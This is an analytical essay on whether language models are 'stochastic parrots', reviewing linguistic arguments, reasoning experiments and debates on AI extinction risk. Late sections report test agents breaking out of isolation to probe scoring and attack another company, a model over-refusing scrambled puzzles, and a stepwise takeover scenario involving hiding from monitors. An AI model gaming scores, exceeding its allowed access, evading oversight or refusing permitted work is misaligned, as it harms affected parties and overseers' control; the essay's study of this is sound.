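Extinction isn't on the list of harms, and Bender (2025) didn't mention it when she summarized the paper in a talk four years later. People who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss extinction warnings are applying it to a question the paper didn't address. Several of the harms also depend on the model being good at something. For example, an extremist group can use a chatbot to recruit people only if some of them believe what it writes.

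### Parrots, autocomplete and pattern generators

"Autocomplete" describes the procedure of predicting one token after another, but not how the network arrives at each prediction. In *The AI reasoning myth*, Lisikh calls chatbots "supercharged autocomplete engines" and concludes that they involve no logic. This doesn't follow, because some predictions may require it. To predict the last line of a calculation reliably, for example, a network may have to do the calculation.

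Calling a language model a "pattern generator" is a claim about where its output comes from. Calling it a "stochastic parrot" adds that the output has no meaning for the system. Someone who talks entirely in clichés reproduces patterns but still means what he says. A model might write a proof that goes well beyond anything in its training text, and Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood the proof. An experiment showing that a model's output is original therefore doesn't refute the claim that the output has no meaning for the model.

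The parrot metaphor has become harder to apply to current systems. The artist and AI critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls it "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026. In another post, *on flocks*, he says he is moving away from the parrot when describing agents and suggests "stochastic flocks" instead. His example is a diagram of the agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Salvaggio is sympathetic to the parrot argument, and his new metaphor doesn't mean he thinks the agents understand anything.

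### Meaning in the relations among words

Some critics of the argument reject its definition of meaning. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning argues that a word's meaning comes from its network of connections to objects or other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has played one knows the word best, but someone who has only been told that it is like an oboe still knows something of its meaning. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and text can provide some of it.

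Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill go further in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), defending conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts in a mind. If they are right, determining whether a model has meanings would require examining how its internal states relate to one another, and a list of its training data would not be enough.

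Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this. They accept that networks learn which words are similar, but call similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning" and note that it wouldn't be enough to build a coconut catapult. The catapult example shows that networks are missing something, but leaves open whether they have learned some meaning, and Bender and Koller concede that BERT, a Google model from 2018, probably had. They therefore disagree with Manning less than the slogans suggest, and partly about whether a system that grasps meaning incompletely can be said to grasp it at all.

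How much of a word's meaning can be learned from text alone may also depend on the word. A definition leaves out a lot of what people know about coconuts, but someone who has learned the definition of a prime number, and how to use it, seems to have missed very little. Bender and Koller include abstract things such as bank accounts among the things outside language, so they need to explain how people connect words to abstract things, since nobody has ever seen a prime number.

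Bender still holds the original view. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that languages have both form and meaning but that language models manipulate only form. She adds that people find this hard to notice because they seem to experience meaning directly in a language they know well.

### Words that belong to a community

Another objection is that the people who wrote the text already connected it to the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Most of us rely on others in this way for words like "quark".

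Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the words in a model's training data have a history of use that goes back through earlier speakers to the things they name, and that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer. On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognize one, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches.

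This is a serious objection to the idea that a learner must have its own contact with an object to refer to it. But Putnam was a speaker who meant to use "elm" as other people do. A photocopier also reproduces words with a long history, and nobody thinks it refers to anything. So the objection applies to language models only if they are enough like members of the language community, and Bender denies that they are when she says they have no communicative intent. Even if a model's words did refer, that would not amount to understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, which requires working out what a speaker wants.

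### Models that learn from more than text

The most damaging objection here is that AI companies no longer train their main models on text alone. Many models also learn from images paired with descriptions, and the later stages of training add people's preferences and the results of running code.

Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from form combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what people intend. Their examples included photographs, and records of conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful. A person's rating of a chatbot's answer seems similar to such a mark, because it partly indicates whether the answer gave her what she wanted. A model trained on the results of running code has likewise received some of the information missing from the Java thought experiment. By Bender and Koller's 2020 standard, systems trained in these ways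 might have learned some meaning, though how much is an open question.

Bender nevertheless writes in her 2026 article that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She discusses human ratings as an example of labour that companies hide and undervalue. That may well be fair to the workers, but if people's judgements go into the training, it is harder to argue that the system has learned from form alone.

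Bender has also responded to a related argument, that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, made this argument in December 2021, citing the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. In slides from a talk, Bender (2026) notes that the same argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. She replies that Agüera y Arcas can't show that language models have inner lives as people do, and that the comparison dehumanises people with disabilities by likening them to something that is plainly not human.

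The moral complaint is understandable, but it doesn't answer the point about concepts. Her 2020 paper contains a better answer. Keller learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one hand while water ran over the other. She couldn't see or hear, but she could learn through touch and another person's attention, as the research on children would suggest. This reply works well against a model that has only read text, but less well against one that has had millions of its answers corrected.

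### If the argument is sound

If the premises are true of a model, it doesn't understand language in the sense of recovering what people intend. That doesn't determine how well the model performs. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. If they are right, a critic can't infer from a system's lack of intelligence that it will perform poorly.

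Bender has sometimes claimed more than this. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She may have meant that a system with no grasp of truth isn't aiming at it. But "by chance" usually means by coincidence, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero didn't become so much better at competition mathematics by coincidence, since its training rewarded correct answers. Even a system that understands nothing can be reliably right, as a working clock is about the time.

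Other critics separate the two questions more carefully. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts that language models "certainly do things" but objects to inferring a humanlike process from the results. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that the issue is what kind of work the models do and who bears the burden, not whether they work.

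In 2020, Bender and Koller considered translation systems that researchers had begun to build from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translations. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict the claim that meaning can't be learned from form. Bender and Koller answered that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. They applied this reasoning only to translation, but their argument doesn't rule out applying it to other tasks.

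## Experiments on whether language models only match patterns

If a language model is only a pattern generator, it should do well on material like its training text and badly on anything else. Its answers should get worse when the names, numbers or layout of a problem change but the logic stays the same. Researchers who look inside the network should find associations between words but no world model, an internal representation of how the things the words refer to are arranged.

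Most of the famous failures come from models that are now between one and three years old, so each needs checking against newer ones.

### Probable answers and improbable ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a network trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using eleven tasks.

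One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. The size of the shift also mattered. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though it is no easier to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

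A similar effect appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to use 7/5 and 31 instead.

This is some of the best evidence the critics have, because McCoy and colleagues derived the effect from the training method before they looked for it. It shows that the statistics of the training text influence the answers, but not that they are the only influence. Even 13 per cent is far more than a system could achieve by guessing likely words, since the correct answers were unlikely ones. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used the same ciphers to study models that write out their steps. A larger shift takes more steps but isn't necessarily rarer online, so the researchers could separate difficulty from familiarity. They found effects of probability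 and memorisation, along with what they call hallmarks of true reasoning.

OpenAI's o1, its first model trained specifically to reason, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. Rare tasks reduced its accuracy much less than they had reduced GPT-4's. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, although it used far more tokens for the second-letter task. On a harder version of a sorting task, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

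### School arithmetic with the numbers changed

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether changing the names and numbers in a math problem affects language models' scores. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, and the researchers suspected that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's score barely fell.

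Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to maths questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced the accuracy of one small Microsoft model by more than 65 per cent, and the strongest models of the time also became less accurate. They suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

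The variation in scores reported in "GSM-Symbolic" is weak evidence that language models only match patterns. One model's scores differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets of questions, and the paper argues that a pupil with real understanding wouldn't vary like this. But if a pupil had an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, her scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically differ by about 18. The variation therefore shows that the model makes mistakes, but reveals little about why. The question in which models wrongly subtracted small kiwis from the total is better evidence, though a child might also assume that a teacher who mentions small kiwis wants them subtracted, and the researchers didn't test any children.

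The failure has mostly disappeared from stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, changed in seven ways at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

Results were more mixed on a harsher test. For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing in a second problem letter by letter. The mathematics stayed the same, and they always told the model the rule for unscrambling the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Two of the open-weight models, which anyone can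 download, lost 47 and 53 per cent.

Gemini scored 99 per cent on the 2024 problems when the text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 per cent when it snaked up and down the columns. Golikov and colleagues attribute this difference to training on text that runs from left to right. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it, which would be a defect but not a failure of reasoning. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so some of the weaker models may have reached the limit while still unscrambling the text.

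A model that relied entirely on how a problem usually looks would have done much worse than GPT-5.4. But the 34-point difference between rows and columns is hard to explain unless the form of the training text still affects even one of the best models of early 2026.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reports the experiment that critics of language models cite most often. They used four puzzles because they could make them harder one step at a time and check every move with software. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor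 may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but solved almost none as the puzzles grew. As the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models failed at about the same size.

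Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so few were in the models' training data. A model that only generates statistical patterns would be expected to do worse on puzzles that are rare in its training data.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that models stop writing out long lists of moves to save space. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they were usually right.

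The first objection is correct, but the second is weaker because, by Lawsen's own calculation, 64,000 tokens are enough for a solution with 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before 9. He ran only a few trials, and many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a pattern generator could reproduce one. He also credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, which made the reply easy to attack but does not affect the arithmetic.

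In a revised version, the Apple team dropped the impossible puzzles and noted that models had already failed with three pairs. They added that in failed attempts at 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, long before the model could have run out of space. To test whether random sampling caused the failures, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its performance still collapsed, slightly sooner than with sampling.

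Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which ruled out the length of the answer as the cause of failure, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without finishing. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model succeeded with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the Apple team now agrees that a larger boat makes River Crossing a different puzzle.

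### What a collapse means

A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the model understands the puzzle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even rare mistakes soon make an error-free solution unlikely. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped on one move in a thousand would finish 8 disks without error 77 per cent of the time, 10 disks 36 per cent and 12 disks only 2 per cent.

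In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often falls by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. They take an abrupt fall as evidence of pattern matching because they assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually. They overlook that occasional slips alone can produce an abrupt fall, as the calculation above shows, although their own paper contains the formula behind it.

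Occasional slips don't fully explain Apple's results, though. A model that makes a mistake on about one move in 40 should solve the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles, even though choosing each move is no harder. Critics can say the short solutions were familiar from the training text and the long ones weren't. Another possibility is that the model had trouble keeping track of more disks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

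Later models show the same kind of limit, but on harder puzzles. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five trivial examples of each of ten logic puzzles, but at the hardest level it solved none of the examples for nine of the ten. On one puzzle, Galaxies, it used about 21,000 tokens on easy examples and 5,400 on hard ones, much like the drop in effort that Apple reported. On another, Keen, it used 40,000 tokens on the hard examples and still failed, so models don't always write less as puzzles get harder.

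The limits also change quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of its benchmarks. In October the researchers gave newer models 50 puzzles from each of three sets. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 per cent of the extremely hard Sudokus, 26 per cent of the hard mazes and all of the hard Snowflake puzzles. In 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures, it reached the output limit. The October results show that such puzzles are not beyond language models, but solving only about a quarter of the mazes is still a poor result for a system that can do advanced mathematics.

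### Orbits without gravity

Test scores are indirect evidence about whether a network has a world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduces a more direct method called an inductive bias probe. Researchers give a trained network a little information about a new task and look at how it fills in the rest. A network that has learned Newton's laws should extrapolate as those laws imply.

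Their main example draws on Kepler, who described how planets move, and Newton, who explained that movement with a force that also accounts for falling apples and tides. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on them. It predicted the forces incorrectly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law.

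The orbit experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, because the network saw only orbits and its training didn't reward finding a law that works elsewhere. Even Kepler, who described orbits accurately, didn't find the law of gravity. Large language models, unlike this network, have read physics textbooks, so they can state and apply Newton's law, although a critic could fairly reply that they got the law from human writing rather than working it out themselves.

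Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have settled on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. By that definition, a network that tracks the positions of the planets could have a world model even if it does not represent the forces that move them.

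### A board inside the network

Othello is played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change many squares. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy, which it could have done by tracking the board or by learning many associations between moves.

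To find out, the researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe worked, but this showed only a correlation. The model's activity contains information about the moves so far, and a sufficiently powerful probe might have computed the board from that. The model might also hold information about the board without using it.

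The researchers therefore changed the activity so that, according to the probe, a disc had switched colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for arrangements that can't occur in a real game. This indicates that the Othello model uses its internal board to predict moves, which the probe's readings alone couldn't establish. A fuel gauge, for example, shows how far a car can go, but pushing the needle up won't take the car any further, because the engine doesn't use the gauge. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, accordingly treat the experiment as evidence about causes.

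A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023), found that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", rather than by color. With those labels, a very simple probe could read the board from the model's internal activations. This strengthened the earlier result, because such a simple probe is much less likely to have worked out the board itself. The researchers could also control the model's moves by adding a list of numbers to those activations or subtracting it from them.

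An obvious objection to the Othello experiments is that a model trained on one small game, with an enormous number of examples, may have little in common with one trained on the internet. One of the collections in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contains nearly 24 million games, more examples than a language model gets on most subjects. However, according to *MetaOthello*, researchers have since found similar representations in models that play chess, and representations of space and time in general language models.

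Another objection is that the model's internal board may be incomplete. When Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello, the models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently. Nanda and colleagues also saw hints that the model uses more than one mechanism towards the end of a game. So the model may combine a rough internal board with shortcuts that are good enough to predict the next move. That would still be more than associations between words, which can't explain why altering one square of the internal board changes the predicted moves in the right way.

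### Rhymes planned in advance

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a place. They also traced how some features activate others.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one that led sensibly to "green". So although the model produces one token at a time, it had already represented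 the end of the line and used it to choose the words before it, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping the state features shouldn't have produced California's capital.

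To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer's rough size along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook does. It had its own working method, but its explanation seems to have come from the training text. In this case, critics who warn against trusting a chatbot's account of its own thinking are right.

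Anthropic has an interest in making its product look sophisticated, and outsiders can't inspect this model's internals. The researchers also said that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are selected successes. The interventions are good evidence about the cases where they work, but nobody knows how typical those cases are.

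### New problems

The most direct way to test whether a model can go beyond its training text is to give it problems that the text didn't contain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

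The last figure comes from the foundation's standard software, which runs every company's model the same way. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The higher score is evidence of what the whole system can do, but the lower one is the fairer comparison with earlier models. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games after the test became famous, which could explain part of the improvement. But the scored games were not public, and the model had to work out their rules.

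FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing only one. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a good reason for suspicion. But Epoch held some back, and the model missed at most one of those.

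Open problems are a stricter test because they have no known answer that could have leaked into the training data. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system that could only repeat known solutions would have solved none. The success rate is low, though, and claims about Erdős problems need care because a solution sometimes turns up in an old paper that nobody had connected with the question.

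### Contaminated and faulty tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering them. The Apple team noticed a possible case when they compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME. People did better on the 2025 edition, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse on it. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 problems had been online for longer.

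SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of programming ability. Models try to fix real problems in public software, and tests check whether the fixes work. In February 2026 OpenAI reported, after an audit, that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 of the 500 problems in the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

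Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while a broken test makes it look worse. The impossible River Crossing puzzles were a broken test that favoured the critics. FrontierMath also had errors, and Epoch's corrections in June 2026 affected 42 per cent of its problems. High and low scores therefore need the same scrutiny, whether they support the critics or the enthusiasts.

Experiments that change a model's internal states are useful here because they don't require test material the model has never seen. If changing the planned rhyme makes the model write a new line, it doesn't matter whether the couplet about the rabbit was in the training data.

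### Which versions of the claim survive

The most literal version of the claim is that a language model recombines passages it has seen, according to how often words occur together. The results on new mathematics and the altered Othello boards rule this out, because the models had no passage to copy. The claim that such systems have no internal world model is also false as a general statement, because researchers found and manipulated one in a model trained only to predict the next Othello move. A particular model may still lack a world model of a particular subject, as the network trained on orbits did for gravity.

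A weaker version of the claim has held up well: language models do better on material that resembles their training text and can fail unexpectedly on material that doesn't. Every generation so far has shown this effect to some degree, from GPT-4's trouble with ciphers to Gemini's with columns. The effect has become much smaller in the best models, and no one knows how far it will shrink. People also do better on familiar material, so the effect alone can't show that a system doesn't reason.

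The remaining version of the claim is compatible with any result. Mirzadeh and colleagues allow that models can search for and match "more abstract reasoning steps", and still call this pattern matching. In that broad sense, writing a new proof is also pattern matching, whether a model or a mathematician does it, so the description gives no reason to expect models to fail at any particular task. A critic who wants to use it to predict what language models can't do has to name a task in advance and accept the result.

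## Whether a pattern generator can be dangerous

TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?*, an essay responding to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, does name in advance a task that it says language models can't do. It argues that "guessing the next word is just not sufficient" for taking over the world. The author doesn't think larger models would be different, because they would still be statistical predictors of words.

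Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Predicting words involves no understanding, reasoning or intention.
3. Nothing can threaten humanity without at least one of these.
4. Therefore a language model can't threaten humanity.

Most of the essay is about premise 2. The author accuses people who believe that machines reason of a logical mistake. They argue that a computer that reasons would describe a solution, and this computer describes a solution, so it reasons. The author compares this to concluding that a robot shot Abraham Lincoln because a robot that shot him would have left him dead, and he is dead.

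A correct answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned, but working instructions for an attack are just as dangerous if the model produced them without reasoning. So even if premises 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion depends on premise 3, which critics rarely defend.

### A virus and a trading program

The TechTalks essay contains a counterexample to premise 3. It calls pandemics a clear and present danger, yet viruses have no understanding or intentions. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century.

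The virus example also undermines the essay's argument that language models can't cause extinction because they learn from fallible humans and so can't exceed human intelligence. Viruses kill people without being more intelligent than them. But they do it by copying themselves inside people's bodies, and a language model has no comparable way to hurt anyone. The example shows that mindless things can be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that language models are.

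Software can also do a lot of damage without understanding anything. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital made unintended trades in the stock market and lost about $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Outside investors had to rescue the firm.

The trading program was dangerous because of what it could do and how quickly it did it. A chatbot that only produces text for one reader can do much less. An agent is closer to the trading program because its output can include commands that tools carry out, so "guessing the next word" is a misleading description of the risk.

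### Behaving as if it had a goal

A chess program can beat you without wanting to win. It defends its king, gives up a pawn for a better position and finds another line of attack if you block the first. The easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and used a chess computer as one of his examples.

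Most arguments for extinction risk require only this kind of behaviour, which comes in degrees. A rough way to measure it is to block the usual route to a result and see whether the system gets there another way. A thermostat, which Seymour compared to a language model, has one route, so if the boiler is broken, the room stays cold. A chess program has many routes, but all of them are chess moves. An agent that can write programs and send messages has routes that its developers never thought of.

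Critics can reply that a language model's apparent goals may be shallow. A small change in the prompt might make it do something else, and any goal it had may disappear when the run ends. That is a reasonable doubt about takeover scenarios, which require a lasting goal.

TechTalks also objects that the scenarios need a machine smart enough to outwit humanity but dumb enough to pursue a silly goal obsessively. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly said in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong.

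But a system could understand a value without acting on it, just as a con artist often understands his victims' values very well. Bostrom calls the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about what is possible. Mitchell may still be right about the systems companies are likely to build, because companies train their models at length to do what people want. The worry is that training may reward something slightly different, such as a high score.

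### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them isolated, but between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

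The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at least 103 runs contained none. This count gives a better idea of how often such actions happen than a single dramatic incident does, but it doesn't measure how serious each one was.

One reading is that these are cases of corporate negligence, and that people describe the programs as if they were human. OpenAI built programs that could break into computers, ran more than a thousand of these programs and failed to contain them. Calling agents "rogue" can shift responsibility from the builders to the product, as can the talk of digital minds that Gebru and her co-authors criticised.

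Safety researchers see early evidence of systems exceeding their instructions. OpenAI didn't ask the agents to attack another company. They did so while pursuing a different goal, as the idea of instrumental convergence would predict. The magazine Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent example of models putting good scores ahead of their designers' wishes.

A company can be negligent and its model can also be dangerous, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If negligence is the whole explanation, competent engineering should prevent further incidents. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August and had another incident in September, which is some evidence that the problem is harder than that, although the company may have been careless again.

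Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general version of the negligence reading, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation, and that because we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, we have little need to study machine takeovers. They reply that if every accident counts as somebody's failing, the claim becomes trivially true of any technology. Finding out which kinds of carelessness matter most still requires studying what the machines might do.

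### From a break-in to extinction

A break-in at a technology company is a very long way from human extinction. For a machine takeover, at least five more things would have to happen:

- Agents would have to pursue a harmful result for months or years, across many separate runs.
- They would have to conceal this from the people monitoring them, or get past every attempt at correction.
- They would need lasting control of computers, electricity and money, as well as people or robots to do physical work.
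- They would need a way to kill or permanently disempower everyone, including people in remote places.
- Organised human resistance would have to fail.

If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent per step, the chance would be about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, which helps to explain why experts' estimates of the overall probability differ so much. The July attack is some evidence about how agents might coordinate and get past controls, but almost none about the physical steps.

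People who used AI to make a pathogen could skip several of these steps, because they would supply the intent and do the physical work themselves, but they would still need a pathogen that could kill everyone.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind scenarios of uncontrollable AI in 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found 188 distinct publications by searching two large databases in September 2024, then excluded those that didn't focus on the subject. The papers made many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, although a takeover would depend on all of these.

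A considerable proportion of the papers also linked loss of control to mental states such as consciousness. One predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. These papers come close to accepting premise 3, since they assume that a machine needs an inner life to become a threat. Critics who answer that chatbots aren't conscious are therefore responding to an argument that scholars have made. Their answer doesn't work against the version of the loss-of-control argument that requires only goal-directed behaviour.

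The review excludes books, blogs and papers outside the two databases, so it misses much of the technical work on AI safety. Its search also ended before the incidents of 2026. It lists the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped bring the fear of extinction into American policy, but he ridiculed that fear in a 2023 essay, arguing that AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, and that researchers should focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require. That is good advice for safety researchers too, because conditions are easier to observe than outcomes.

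### Whether humans could step in

Some critics accept that superintelligence is possible but think people would have several chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker for the shortest version of this argument. His advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one".

Blake Richards and colleagues argued in *Noema* in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and so would have a reason to keep us alive, as we have a reason to keep the plants that produce our oxygen. They said it could do without us only if the whole economy were automated. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through deliberate misuse.

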